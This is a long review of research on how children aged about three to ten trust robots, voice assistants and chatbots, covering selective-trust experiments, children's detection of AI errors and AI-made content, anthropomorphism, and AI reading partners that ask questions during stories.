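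In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, Li and Yow (2024) tested 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 in 2017 and 2018. Each child watched a woman or a Nao robot name familiar objects, such as a ball or a book, either always correctly or always incorrectly. The same informant then named objects the child had never seen, and the researchers recorded whether the child accepted the new names. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the woman copied the robot's movements, and a separate experimenter asked the questions so that children would not feel they had to agree with the informant.

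Children trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman. When the informant had been wrong, the younger half of the children, up to about four years and seven months, were more willing to believe the woman than the robot. The older half distrusted both about equally. Li and Yow had earlier described this difference among preschoolers in general, in a conference summary covering 120 children, *Do children really have a trust bias?* Splitting the children by age narrowed the difference to the younger half, but left only about 15 children in each combination of age, informant and accuracy.

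Stower, Kappas and Sommer seem to have found the reverse. They showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 online videos of a human and a robot naming things. Both were reliable for some children, and only the human or only the robot was for others. Children generally believed whichever one had been right, but when both had been right they leaned towards the robot. They also tended to prefer it socially. Dolan (2024) reports in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* that they more often chose it as a friend, a teacher and someone to tell a secret to.

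| | Li and Yow | Stower and colleagues | Flanagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 3–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 |
| Informants each child met | One | Two | One |
| What the child decided | Whether to accept a name | Whose name to believe | Which of three names to pick |
| Who was wrong | The informant, always or never | One of the two, or neither | The partner, after four right answers |
| Robot compared with human | Less trusted when wrong, by younger children only | Preferred when both were right | No overall difference |

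The first two results conflict less than they seem to. Li and Yow found a difference only between informants who had been wrong, and Stower and colleagues never showed a child two unreliable informants. Both studies compared accurate informants, and there Li and Yow found no difference, while Stower and colleagues found that children leaned towards the robot. The number of informants each child met could explain this. A child who meets one accurate informant has good reason to believe it, whether it is a human or a robot, but a child choosing between two equally accurate informants needs another basis for the choice. The children in Stower and colleagues' study liked the robot, which may be why they favoured it.

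Children may also explain human and robot errors differently. In the study by Stower and colleagues, they tended to say that the unreliable human, but not the unreliable robot, did things on purpose. Li and Yow's youngest children nevertheless forgave the robot less readily than the human, although an unintended error might seem easier to forgive. Perhaps they thought that a woman who calls a ball a book is joking and may stop, while a robot that does so is broken and will carry on, but no one has tested this.

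The age trends are harder to reconcile. Dolan reports that in the online study the youngest children were keenest on the robot and older ones leaned more towards the human, while in Singapore the youngest favoured the human, at least after errors. The children in the online study took part with their parents' help, and many had probably never seen such a robot, so novelty may have played a part. The two studies also differed in country and in how they measured trust. An experiment would have to vary these factors one at a time to show which matters.

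Di Dio and colleagues studied whether trust recovers after wrong answers. In their game, a person or a robot guessed which of two boxes hid a doll, and then the child guessed. The partner was right until the child had followed its guess three times in a row, then wrong until the child stopped following it, then right again. Children aged 3 to 9 took about one round longer to regain trust in the partner than to trust it initially. Those who understood that people can hold false beliefs tended to trust the partner less, which was reasonable because it couldn't see the doll either.

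By about age five, children seem to care more about whether an informant has been right than whether it is human. *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) summarises an experiment in which five-year-olds preferred to learn from a competent robot over an incompetent human, while three-year-olds had no preference. It made no difference whether the robot looked like a person or a truck. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) reports much the same for informants that gestured instead of speaking.

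Children who favour a voice assistant can evidently change their minds when they can tell that it is wrong. Li and colleagues had found that Chinese children preferred Xiaoai, a smart speaker that families own, to a woman. In a second experiment, with 90 children aged 3 to 5, they varied who was accurate. The children's preference for the speaker disappeared when it gave wrong answers, though three-year-olds were less sensitive to accuracy than four- and five-year-olds.

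### Zebras and space aliens

Children can also respond to errors by checking the next claim for themselves. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024), in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, tested this with 60 children aged 4 to 6 in parks around San Francisco Bay. Each child heard 12 statements about animals from a touchscreen e-book and judged whether each was right or wrong. All 12 were true for half the children, while the other half heard four false ones, such as "Zebras have red and green stripes", which accompanied a picture of an ordinary zebra.

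The next chapter of the e-book showed 20 aliens called zorpies wearing sunglasses, and included the statement that all zorpies have exactly three eyes under their glasses. Every zorpie shown did have three eyes. A child could tap a zorpie to take off its glasses, and after each tap could accept the statement, reject it or check another zorpie.

Children who had heard only true statements about animals checked 2.17 zorpies on average, compared with 6.63 for those who had heard some false ones. Some of them checked all or nearly all 20, which raised the average, but the difference remained when the researchers capped each child's count at eight. All but three of the 60 children then accepted the statement, so hearing falsehoods had made them more careful without making them disbelieve everything.

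The extra checking would have helped if the statement had been false. If two of the 20 zorpies did not have three eyes, a child who checked two zorpies would have about a 19% chance of finding at least one exception, and a child who checked seven would have a 59% chance. Orticio and colleagues' simulations, which used the children's actual choices, likewise showed that those who had encountered false statements would have been more likely to find an exception.

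A second experiment, with 62 children aged 4 to 7, replaced the e-book with what looked like search results, each read in a different voice. The share of false statements about animals ranged from none to 80% across five groups. The more falsehoods children heard, the more zorpies they checked, even though the falsehoods did not all come from one speaker. Older children, especially the seven-year-olds, adjusted their checking more, but the first experiment found no such age difference, and each group in the second had only 12 or 13 children.

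Orticio and colleagues conclude that giving children only cleaned-up information may leave them too trusting. In both experiments, the information children had been given earlier affected how much they checked, and in the first, those who had heard nothing false checked least. A child who uses a chatbot that is nearly always right is in much the same position.

It is less clear whether deliberately showing children false claims would protect them. The children saw the zorpies straight after the animals, and the psychologist Judith Danovitch says in Scientific American's *Four-Year-Olds Respond to Misinformation by Exercising Instinctive Skepticism Muscles* that no one yet knows whether the effect lasts or extends to other subjects. Checking was also unusually easy, because all the evidence was on the screen and each check took one tap. Orticio and colleagues cite research in which preschoolers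 rarely looked for more evidence even when what they had seen contradicted what someone had told them.

The errors were also easy to spot, because a four-year-old knows that zebras are not red and green and could see this in the picture. Orticio and colleagues expect that false statements children cannot detect would probably not lead them to check more often.

### An answer that a six-year-old cannot check

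Suppose a six-year-old sees a half Moon at bedtime and asks an AI toy why it isn't round. The toy replies that the Earth's shadow is covering the other half and will have moved away by next week. This is false, because the Earth's shadow falls on the Moon only during a lunar eclipse. At other times the Sun lights half of the Moon, and people on Earth see more or less of the lit half as the Moon orbits the Earth. Current chatbots normally get this right.

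The child can count the answer against the toy only if she finds out that it is wrong, and no buzzer marks the error as it does in the word-guessing game. She has seen shadows, and the Moon does look partly covered, so nothing she knows contradicts the answer. Watching the sky can even seem to confirm it, because a half Moon in the evening is usually on its way to being full, and a week later the Moon is round, just as the toy predicted. She could ask her father, but many adults believe the shadow explanation too.

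Suppose she asks the toy 100 questions in a month and already knows the answers to 20, such as what noise a cow makes. The toy gets all 20 right. It gets 8 of the other 80 wrong, but she doesn't notice, so as far as she can tell it has never made a mistake. If it had got 40 of those 80 wrong, she would still have seen 20 correct answers out of 20, so even if she tracked accuracy perfectly, she couldn't tell an accurate toy from an inaccurate one. Those 20 are also the easiest questions, so a perfect score on them is a poor guide to the rest.

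Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, point out that children often can't judge the accuracy of what they hear at school, for instance that a muscle the size of a fist pumps their blood. To find out what children go by instead, the researchers showed 115 children in and around Paris, aged about 4 to 11, a rabbit and a cow explaining invented words. One animal said only that "a dibleur is a dibleur", which has to be true, while the other said that a dibleur is a bird, which might be false.

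Children preferred to ask and believe the animal that told them something new, and 98 of 114 said it was better at explaining. For another group, the researchers replaced the invented words with familiar ones, so the more informative animal now said things like "a bird is a shoe". Those children preferred the animal that said nothing new.

In a second study, with 159 children, Bernard and colleagues found that children also think whoever gives more detail knows more. They thought that someone who called dibleurs birds with a very long yellow beak knew more about them than someone who just called them birds. From about the age of five, they thought so even when the speakers contradicted each other. This assumption works fairly well with people, who find it hard to invent convincing detail about something they know nothing about. But a language model can invent such detail in seconds, and Bernard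 and colleagues warn that these systems may seem highly competent before anyone has checked what they say.

*You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014) found that children aged four and five would rather believe a confident speaker than a hesitant one. When the hesitant speaker had been right in the past and the confident one wrong, older children were more likely to side with the hesitant speaker. But children can only make this correction if they know who was right before.

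If the six-year-old also asked her grandfather about the Moon, he might say he isn't sure but thinks it has to do with where the Sun is. He would be closer to the truth than the toy, but the toy gave more detail and didn't hesitate, so both cues would favour the toy.

A toy or chatbot that admitted its doubts would help a child spot wrong answers, but children don't seem to want one. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* reports on 44 chatbots that American second- and third-graders, aged about seven to nine, built from photographs or drawings of toys. The children could choose how sure each chatbot sounded, and they set none to the lowest level, at which a chatbot says things like "I'm not sure, but...". The paper also cites research in which learners accepted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that expressed uncertainty.

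### Looking for a chatbot's mistakes

Bakhtiari and Girouard's *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots* reports early results from a University of Michigan study of whether children aged 7 to 14 can spot a chatbot's errors. Each child sees two statements from a pair of adults, doctors or chatbots, says which of the two made an error, and then chooses which one to ask further questions. Younger children identified the error less often.

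This result is preliminary, based on 149 of a planned 288 children, and the summary doesn't say how large the age difference was or whether it was greater for chatbots than for people. The type of error also matters. Murugavel and Girouard had planned to include fabricated answers, logical errors and typos, but Bakhtiari and Girouard attribute the age difference partly to older children's greater skill at spotting grammatical errors. A seven-year-old who misses a grammatical error may not read very well yet, and wouldn't necessarily miss a false statement that she heard.

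The task was also easier than real life in one respect, because the children knew that one of the two statements contained an error. Younger children did worse even with this help, so six-year-olds would probably find it harder still, but the study didn't include them.

Older people also miss some wrong answers. The students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* caught obvious errors but tended to miss subtle ones in subjects they didn't know well. A six-year-old is new to almost every subject, and so can check far fewer answers than an adult can.

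One way around this is to show children AI failing at something they can judge for themselves. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It* (2025) describes AI Puzzlers, a game that researchers designed with children and played with 6- to 12-year-olds. Players look at pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns the first into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Generative AI still did poorly on such puzzles at the time, so a child who had solved one could see that the AI's answer was wrong. The game depends on tasks that a child can do and the AI can't, and these are becoming rarer as models improve.

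## What children think an AI is

A child can believe that a machine is alive, that it thinks, or that its answers are right, and she can believe any one of these without the others. For example, she may think that a smart speaker has thoughts even though she knows it was made in a factory, and still expect it to be wrong sometimes.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that isn't human. It includes believing that a machine is alive or that it thinks, but overtrust depends most directly on believing that the machine is right. When researchers asked children aged six to ten about these beliefs, nearly all said an AI was not alive, about half said it could think for itself, and most said it was not always correct.

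### A teacher or a "SmartBot"

In *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) tested 37 American children aged 6 to 10 over Zoom. An experimenter told each child about a teacher, Ms. Shelby, and a "SmartBot" that could write texts and make pictures. The child saw a short story about space that Ms. Shelby had supposedly written, then watched the experimenter type a request into a box and the SmartBot produce a similar story. The experimenter repeated the demonstration with a picture of a golden retriever.

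The child then judged whether each of 128 items (32 short texts, 32 pictures of objects, 32 works of art and 32 faces) came from Ms. Shelby or the SmartBot, knowing that exactly half came from each. The human texts were passages of 30 to 35 words from children's non-fiction books, and ChatGPT wrote the others to match them in subject and length. The same synthetic voice read every text aloud, so children did not need to read well.

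Children were right 49% of the time, about what they would have scored by guessing. A comparison group of 49 adults aged 18 to 34 scored 59%.

| Type of item | Children's accuracy | Compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 54% | Better |
| Art | 51% | No clear difference |
| Texts | 47% | Possibly worse |
| Faces | 43% | Worse |

Langer and colleagues report the result for texts as clearly worse than guessing, but they used a test that looks for a difference in only one direction, and they chose it after seeing whether the scores were above or below chance. A two-sided test on the same figures would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

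Langer and colleagues also conclude that the children were biased towards answering "human", even though the children knew that half the items came from the SmartBot. Such a bias alone can't explain a score below 50%. A child who answered "Ms. Shelby" for all 32 faces would get the 16 real ones right and the 16 artificial ones wrong, a score of exactly half. To get only 14 right, close to the children's average, she would have to judge more of the artificial faces real than of the real ones, for instance 10 artificial and 8 real. The "sensitivity scores" that Langer and colleagues offer as evidence of bias measure this kind of mix-up, not whether the children said "human" more often overall.

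Adults make similar mistakes. Langer and colleagues cite research in which adults could not tell artificial faces from real ones and tended to take the artificial ones for human.

A child who fails this task does not necessarily trust AI too much. A short passage about the Moon can be accurate whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a six-year-old who asks a smart speaker a question knows where the answer comes from. Telling the sources apart matters more when nobody labels them, as with many pictures online.

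### Technology at home

Children whose parents reported more technology use at home did worse at the task. The correlation was −0.52, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring this shows that technology use was associated with about a quarter of the variation in accuracy in this group. Because only 37 children took part, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.73 to −0.24.

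Langer and colleagues describe this as a link with "spending more time on digital devices", but their questionnaire did not ask about time. It asked parents how often their child had used each of several kinds of technology in the past week, including televisions, tablets, voice assistants and robot vacuum cleaners, and scored each kind 0, 1 or 2. A child who used six kinds for five minutes a day would score 12, while a child who used only a tablet, for five hours a day, would score 2.

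The correlation doesn't prove that the devices caused the poor scores, because homes with many gadgets may differ from other homes in ways the researchers did not measure. Experience with AI doesn't obviously explain the scores either, because every parent said their child had never used generative AI. But the parents may have been mistaken, because some children explained their choices by saying that a picture looked "AI-generated", even though the experimenter had spoken only of a SmartBot.

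The age of the test material might have caused the result. The pictures of objects and art came from Gemini 1.0, an early version of Google's model, and the faces from an older type of image generator. Langer and colleagues suggest that children who use many devices may have seen polished work from newer models and so expect AI pictures to be flawless. They would have taken a blurry background as a sign of a human photographer. If so, these children might do better than others on newer material.

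The size of the correlation is also puzzling. About two-thirds of people guessing on 128 items would score within four or five percentage points of 50%. The children's sensitivity scores imply that their accuracy varied by about the same amount, so much of the variation may have been luck. That would leave little difference in skill for technology use to explain. Age, vocabulary and reasoning ability did not predict accuracy. A larger study would need to find the correlation again before parents could draw conclusions from it.

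### Alive, thinking, always right

After the task, the experimenter asked the children what the SmartBot was like. Their answers are more useful than their accuracy for understanding trust.

| Question about the SmartBot | Children who said yes |
|---|---|
| Is it alive? | 5% |
| Does it have feelings? | 22% |
| Does it think for itself? | 49% |
| Does it make decisions? | 49% |
| Does it choose to do things? | 51% |
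| Does it always give you correct information? | 22% |

Only 8 of the 37 children said that the SmartBot always gives correct information. This is evidence against the claim that children see AI as infallible, although the sample is small and the true share could be from about 11% to 37%.

The answer that the SmartBot is not always correct is weaker evidence that children are suitably cautious. A child should give that answer whether she thinks the SmartBot makes one mistake a year or is wrong half the time, so it doesn't show whether she would suspect a mistake in something she has just heard. In the demonstration, the SmartBot had also made up a story and a picture of a dog, so some children may not have thought of it as a source of information.

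Older children gave similar answers about voice assistants. Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026), in *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, asked 289 Italian pupils aged 9 to 11 whether what a voice assistant says is always true. Fifty said yes, 52 said no, 147 said "sometimes" and 41 had never thought about it. A child who has never thought about how often a voice assistant is right can still accept its answers.

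About 85% of the same pupils said that tools such as Alexa and ChatGPT seemed at least a bit intelligent, so many of them must have thought that an intelligent machine could still say untrue things. Among 85 of the pupils, Ragone and colleagues found no reliable relationship between trust in technology in general and trust in a particular system.

Langer and colleagues report that the children credited the SmartBot with about as much "agency" as the teacher, 0.43 against 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. The teacher's score is suspiciously low. Three of the four agency questions were whether she makes decisions, chooses to do things and thinks for herself, so she should have scored at least 0.75. She scored only 0.54 on the questions about experience, which included whether she was alive and had feelings. Perhaps the children treated her as a character in a game. Whatever the reason, the comparison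 is weak evidence about whether they think an AI has a mind like a person's.

Younger children gave more sensible answers about people they knew. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) had 23 American children aged 5 and 6 make up stories with a parent and with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4. The children then answered yes-or-no questions about each partner, taken from a questionnaire that Di Dio and colleagues had used to ask children about a robot. Both teams found that children credited the human with more mental abilities than the machine.

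| Ability (score out of 5) | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing, such as understanding and learning | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Imagining, such as pretending and joking | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Feeling, such as happiness and sadness | 3.6 | 4.9 |

Fluffo's score for feelings seems high compared with the 22% of children who said the SmartBot had feelings. Age may explain some of the gap, but the two machines also seemed very different. Fluffo had a moving face, greeted each child by name and supposedly lived in the nearby mountains, while the SmartBot responded to requests typed into a box. Only two of the 23 children had used a chatbot before.

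A child who answers yes to a question about Fluffo may not firmly believe it. Children will say that Winnie-the-Pooh likes honey without thinking he is real. The high score for knowing also concerns whether Fluffo can understand and learn, and a child can believe that it can without expecting everything it says to be true. Kim and colleagues found no link between the children's ratings and how much they talked to Fluffo or whether they wanted it as a partner again, but a group of 23 is too small to rule one out.

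Children can also know what a chatbot is and still treat it as a companion. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies of people under 18 using chatbots based on large language models. In eight of them, children seemed to do both at once. A child might say that people had programmed the chatbot, then ask what its favourite colour was or whether it was happy. When a chatbot went silent, some children said it was hungry, tired or dead. Jayathilake and Ma interpret such behaviour as a willing suspension of disbelief, which seems right for much of it, since children do the same with dolls.

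The review also concludes that the youngest children mostly lack this double awareness, and so lack protection when they need it most. It can't establish this, though it may be true, because few of its 35 studies included children under six, and the most commonly studied age was 12. When a study covered several ages, the review also counted its findings under every developmental stage involved. If no study reports that five-year-olds recognise a chatbot's limits, that may be because hardly anyone has looked.

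In ten of the studies, children treated chatbots as human-like even when the chatbots appeared as animals, a tree or a lagoon. Jayathilake and Ma suggest that conversation alone may be enough to make a machine seem human, so making it look less human would do little to change how children see it. This is plausible, but children also readily give human qualities to talking animals in picture books, so an animal chatbot is a poor test of the effect of conversation alone.

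### Whether a machine with a mind is easier to believe

Like much similar work, *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) connects anthropomorphism to trust in two steps. It describes how fluent, human-like speech leads people to attribute thoughts and feelings to a machine, and how this can lead children to trust it too much. The paper presents this as background and does not test it. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) report in *The Minds That Matter* that the evidence for the second step is mixed. They took a more direct approach, telling children what kind of mind each robot had and then measuring what difference it made.

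Three studies involved 287 American children aged 6 to 9, who saw pictures of small humanoid robots that differed only in colour. The "Mind" robot could figure things out, remember, make choices and talk. The "Heart" robot could feel happy, sad or loving, and knew what was nice and what was mean. The "Body" robot could feel hunger, pain and tiredness, and a fourth robot could do none of these things. In the second study, 96 children rated each robot from 0 to 3.

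| Robot | How smart is it? | How nice is it? | Would you like to learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.02 |
| Heart | 1.51 | 2.45 | 1.62 |
| Body | 1.34 | 2.02 | 1.51 |
| None of these | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.99 |

The children rated the Mind, Heart and Body robots as about equally similar to themselves, but they most wanted to learn from the Mind robot, so they weren't simply choosing the one that seemed most human. Their choice makes sense, because the Mind robot could think, remember things and work them out.

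In the third study, a test of selective trust, two robots gave different names for an unfamiliar object, and 48 children each chose which name to believe. From about age seven and a half, children chose the Mind robot's name over the Heart robot's more often than chance. Younger children showed no reliable preference. Another 48 children chose which robot's example to follow when giving stickers, toys and cookies to children who had none. They did not favour Mind over Heart at any age.

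A six-year-old may therefore believe what a machine tells her as readily when it seems loving as when it seems clever. If so, a toy that says it cares about her could get her to believe what it says about dinosaurs without showing that it knows anything about them. The evidence is thin, though, because only about half of the 48 children in the naming test were under eight, and the test could have missed a modest preference in such a small group.

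The third study also left out the robot with no mental abilities, so it can't show that children believe a machine more because it has a mind. In the ratings, children were least willing to learn from that robot, but they had just heard that it could not understand anything. At home, a child has to work out for herself what a toy's mind is like from how it talks. A chatbot can sound both clever and caring, so she may not be able to separate the two qualities as neatly as the researchers did.

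### What children mean by "trustworthy"

Asking children directly whether they trust a chatbot does not settle the matter. In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) let 63 pupils at an American school question a chatbot about dinosaurs, astronomy or sneakers for three to ten minutes. Twenty-three were first-graders, aged about seven, and the rest were 12 to 14. The 2023 test used a language model that is now badly out of date, and adults helped the first-graders type.

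Vahedian Movahed and Martin report a high level of trust. Some pupils tested the chatbot with questions they could already answer. One seventh-grader asked how big a T. rex was and which dinosaur could fly, and decided from the correct replies that the chatbot was reliable. This is a sensible start, but the examples of checking all come from seventh-graders, so they don't show that seven-year-olds would think to do it.

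The survey evidence is weaker still. Only 31 pupils, eight of them first-graders, returned the written questionnaire. About half of those who responded would tell the chatbot a secret or ask it for advice, while others refused, including one who wrote "this is AI and I don't trust it". One pupil who would share a secret had earlier asked the chatbot for its favourite shoe brand. It replied that its "personal favorite is Nike", and she was delighted because that was her favourite too. Children sometimes attribute preferences to a chatbot because its replies are worded as if it had them.

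Children may also call a chatbot "trustworthy" because it does what it was built to do, even if its answers are false. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, pupils aged 10 to 13 made 34 chatbots for hobbies and entertainment, and set up ten of them to give wrong or nonsensical answers on purpose. One pupil, who had built both a science chatbot and a deliberately false one, called them "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well".

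That is a reasonable way to talk about a tool, since a joke pen that squirts water is reliable if it squirts every time. But a child who says she trusts a chatbot may mean only that it works as intended. Surveys with questions about trust but not truth, such as the *Ask Me Anything* questionnaire, can't distinguish this from a belief that the chatbot's answers are true.

Some pupils thought they could make a chatbot accurate by giving it a rule. One middle-school pupil told a chatbot to double-check its information and reported that this "helped a lot", because double-checking then appeared in its on-screen reasoning. However, the researchers had designed the platform to give false answers when it rated a pupil's instructions as too vague, and to stop once the instructions improved, so the errors may have stopped for that reason, whether or not the chatbot checked anything. Telling an ordinary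 chatbot to be accurate would not be enough to make it accurate.

The researchers did not interview the youngest pupils, aged about seven to nine, so it is less clear what they meant by trust. A teacher recalled one who could not trust a chatbot modelled on a character from a class story because the character had eaten everyone's picnic. This child seems to have been judging the character's behaviour rather than the accuracy of the chatbot's answers.

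These pupils never set their chatbots' confidence to the lowest level, but the control started in the middle, so a child could avoid the lowest level by leaving it alone. The average setting implies that about 30 of the 44 chatbots were set to the highest level, which is better evidence that children of this age like a chatbot to sound sure of itself.

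## AI reading partners built for young children

In most of the experiments so far, a child had a question and a machine answered it. Ying Xu, an education researcher at Harvard University, and her colleagues have built conversational AI that asks the child questions instead. It reads a story aloud or plays a character in a science programme, stopping to ask about it and replying to what the child says. Children aged three to seven generally understood more after these conversations than after only listening or watching.

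This is the best evidence that conversational AI can help children this age learn. But most of these systems used questions and replies that people had written in advance, so the results provide little evidence about what a child gains from asking ChatGPT her own questions.

### A story from a smart speaker or an adult

Young children get more out of a story when the adult reading it stops to ask questions and builds on their answers, a method called dialogic reading. *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Xu, Aubele and Vigil, 2022) tested whether a smart speaker could do the same. The study randomly assigned 117 American children aged 3 to 6, on average nearly five, to four groups. Each child looked at a picture book while a Google Home Mini or an adult read it aloud.

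In two of the groups, the speaker or adult also asked nine questions during the story. Six had answers in the text, such as "What did the bears break?", and three required the child to work something out or sum up part of the story. Every child then took a test of ten new questions, scored out of 23.

| Average score out of 23 | Smart speaker | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Reading with questions | 11.6 | 11.2 |
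| Reading only | 8.7 | 9.9 |

The conversation raised scores by about half a standard deviation, after adjustment for age, vocabulary and experience with voice assistants. That would move a child from the middle of a class to ahead of nearly 70% of it. Whether the speaker or the adult asked the questions made no detectable difference. Children who listened to the speaker without any questions scored lowest.

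A second paper, *Same benefits, different communication patterns* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), appears to describe 90 of the same children, because its three groups match groups in the first paper in size and vocabulary scores. Children who talked with the speaker understood slightly less than those who talked with the adult, by 0.2 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true gap could be anything from about 0.6 standard deviations in the adult's favour to 0.2 in the speaker's, so "same benefits" is a stronger claim than the data support.

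The adult also had to follow the speaker's script, which made the comparison fair to the machine but ruled out much of what people are good at. A grandmother reading about the broken seashell might remind the child of the vase he broke last week and ask how he felt. The experiment shows that a smart speaker can deliver a good script about as well as an adult can, at least for one book and a test right after the reading.

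### Question, answer and hint

The largest of these experiments is also the closest to the five-to-seven age group. In *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows* (2024), Xu, He and colleagues tested 246 children aged 4 to 7, with an average age of 6.2. Nearly all were Hispanic or Latino, and they attended one school in the western United States. They watched two 11-minute episodes of *Elinor Wonders Why*, an animated science series from the American public broadcaster PBS.

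One group saw the ordinary episodes. A second saw versions in which Elinor, the main character, asked questions, paused and then gave a standard reply whatever the child had said. For the third group, her reply depended on the child's answer, which psychologists call a contingent response. There were about ten such exchanges in each episode. In one about how to make a cardboard car go faster, they worked like this:

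1. Elinor has tried several changes to her car. She asks the child which of them made it faster.
2. Software turns the child's spoken answer into text and sorts it into a category that the researchers prepared, such as the car's shape, colour or engine.
3. If the child says it was the shape, Elinor agrees and adds the reason: the car is now streamlined, pointy at the front and round in the middle.
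4. If the child is wrong or doesn't know, Elinor gives a hint. Here she offers a choice between the new colour, the cupholder and the new shape.
5. If the child is still wrong, Elinor explains the answer and the story continues.

Some hints make a comparison instead of offering a choice. When a child can't say why a snake sheds its skin, Elinor mentions a friend whose old shirt has become too tight. The child still has to connect the shirt to the snake on her own. A child who says nothing gets encouragement first and then an explanation.

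| Version of the episodes | Average score out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Elinor responds to the child's answer | 28.4 |
| Elinor asks, then gives a standard reply | 26.9 |
| Elinor asks nothing | 25.1 |

Children who had real exchanges with Elinor scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who saw the ordinary episodes, after adjustment for age, language skills and earlier science knowledge. About half of this advantage seems to come from being asked questions, since children who got standard replies also did better than those who heard no questions. The other half, from replies that fitted the child's answer, is less certain because it only just reached statistical significance, and fell just short when Xu and colleagues included four children they had excluded for very low scores.

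The children also did better on questions that applied the science to new situations, so they had not just memorized Elinor's lines. Part of the gain may come from hearing the science again, because her replies restated the main point. *Contingent interaction with a television character promotes children's science learning and engagement* (Xu, Vigil and colleagues, 2022), an earlier experiment with 77 children aged 4 to 6, has the same problem. Children who talked with Elinor about how bees make honey scored 16.0 out of 28, against 13.5 for those who just watched, but the episode with conversation was four minutes longer.

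Children also kept talking more when Elinor's replies reflected what they had said. In the larger experiment, they answered 78% of her questions when she replied this way and 69% when she gave standard replies. With responsive replies, the odds that a child would answer rose by about 5% with each question, while with standard replies they fell slightly. Over ten questions, a 5% rise each time would increase a child's chance of answering from 72% to about 80%. Children apparently notice when a character's replies are unrelated to what they said.

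In the honey experiment, four-year-olds answered 68% of the questions and six-year-olds answered 93%. The software also recognised only 72% of the younger children's words, compared with 85% of the older children's. When the software could not interpret a good answer, Elinor gave a neutral reply, so she never told a child that a right answer was wrong.

It is less clear which children gain most. Neither vocabulary nor English skills made a reliable difference in Xu's experiments, but half of the children in the story experiment had vocabularies at or above roughly the 83rd percentile for their age. In *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues tested 148 children from less well-off families in Beijing, who were nearly six years old on average. The chatbot again helped about as much as a person, but the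 gains in comprehension depended on how good a child's language already was. If that holds elsewhere, children with the weakest language skills may benefit least from AI reading partners.

A newer experiment added a human partner to the television test. *Examining Children's Scientific Misconceptions from an Educational Video*, a conference poster from April 2026, compared four versions of Elinor's snake episode among 124 children aged 4 to 7. According to the poster's summary, children who talked with the AI character showed the fewest misconceptions, at 11.6%. The summary gives no figure for children who talked with a person, so the size of the difference between the two groups is unclear.

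### What children say to a person

Adults did better at getting children to talk. For the second paper on the bear story, Xu and colleagues used video recordings of the sessions to score each child's answers to the nine questions.

| Children's answers | To the adult | To the smart speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer, easier questions | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Words per answer, harder questions | 7.8 | 5.8 |
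| Different words per answer, harder questions | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Relevance (out of 2) | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| Correct answers | 52% | 51% |
| Clarity of speech (out of 2) | 1.87 | 1.93 |

The children were as likely to answer correctly with the AI partner as with the adult. But when a question took some thought, their answers to the adult were about a third longer and more varied. The test on the story could not detect this difference, even though putting complicated thoughts into words is one of the skills children can practise by reading with someone.

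Children also volunteered more to an adult than to the speaker. Xu and colleagues divided the recordings into five-second stretches and counted those in which a child said something about the story. Without questions, children did so in 9% of stretches with the adult and 3% with the speaker. With questions, the figures were 18% and 13%.

The researchers suggest that an adult encourages a child to say more by looking at her while she thinks. Children may also be unsure how to talk to a speaker, or less interested in doing so. But the children spoke a little more clearly to the speaker, perhaps because they thought it needed help.

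A few words per answer hardly matter over 15 minutes, but they could if a speaker took over most of a child's bedtime stories for a year. These experiments can't show what would happen then because they lasted a single session.

### From scripts to language models

A scripted reading partner needs someone to write questions, expected answers and replies for every book. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory*, review 53 studies of language models in family learning and describe how this has changed. Older systems compared a child's words with a list of expected answers. If matching failed, the family had to repeat or rephrase what the child had said. StoryBuddy, an intermediate system, generated its own questions from a storybook but still chose its replies by fixed rules. Newer systems can generate both questions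 and replies during the conversation.

In *StoryPal*, He, Gastón-Panthaki and colleagues (2025) tried an AI reading partner of the same name with 23 children aged 4 to 7. StoryPal follows the steps that parents learn in dialogic reading courses. It might ask what the child sees on the page, confirm that it is a caterpillar, add that it is a very hungry caterpillar looking for food, and then ask her what kind of caterpillar it is. It can also ask whether she has ever felt scared like the bear in the story and respond to whatever she says, which a script could not do for every possible answer.

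This flexibility means that nobody has approved the replies beforehand. He and colleagues note that a language model needs extra safeguards against inappropriate responses, unlike a script written and checked by people. A model can also misstate what happened in the story, while Elinor could only use lines that the researchers had written.

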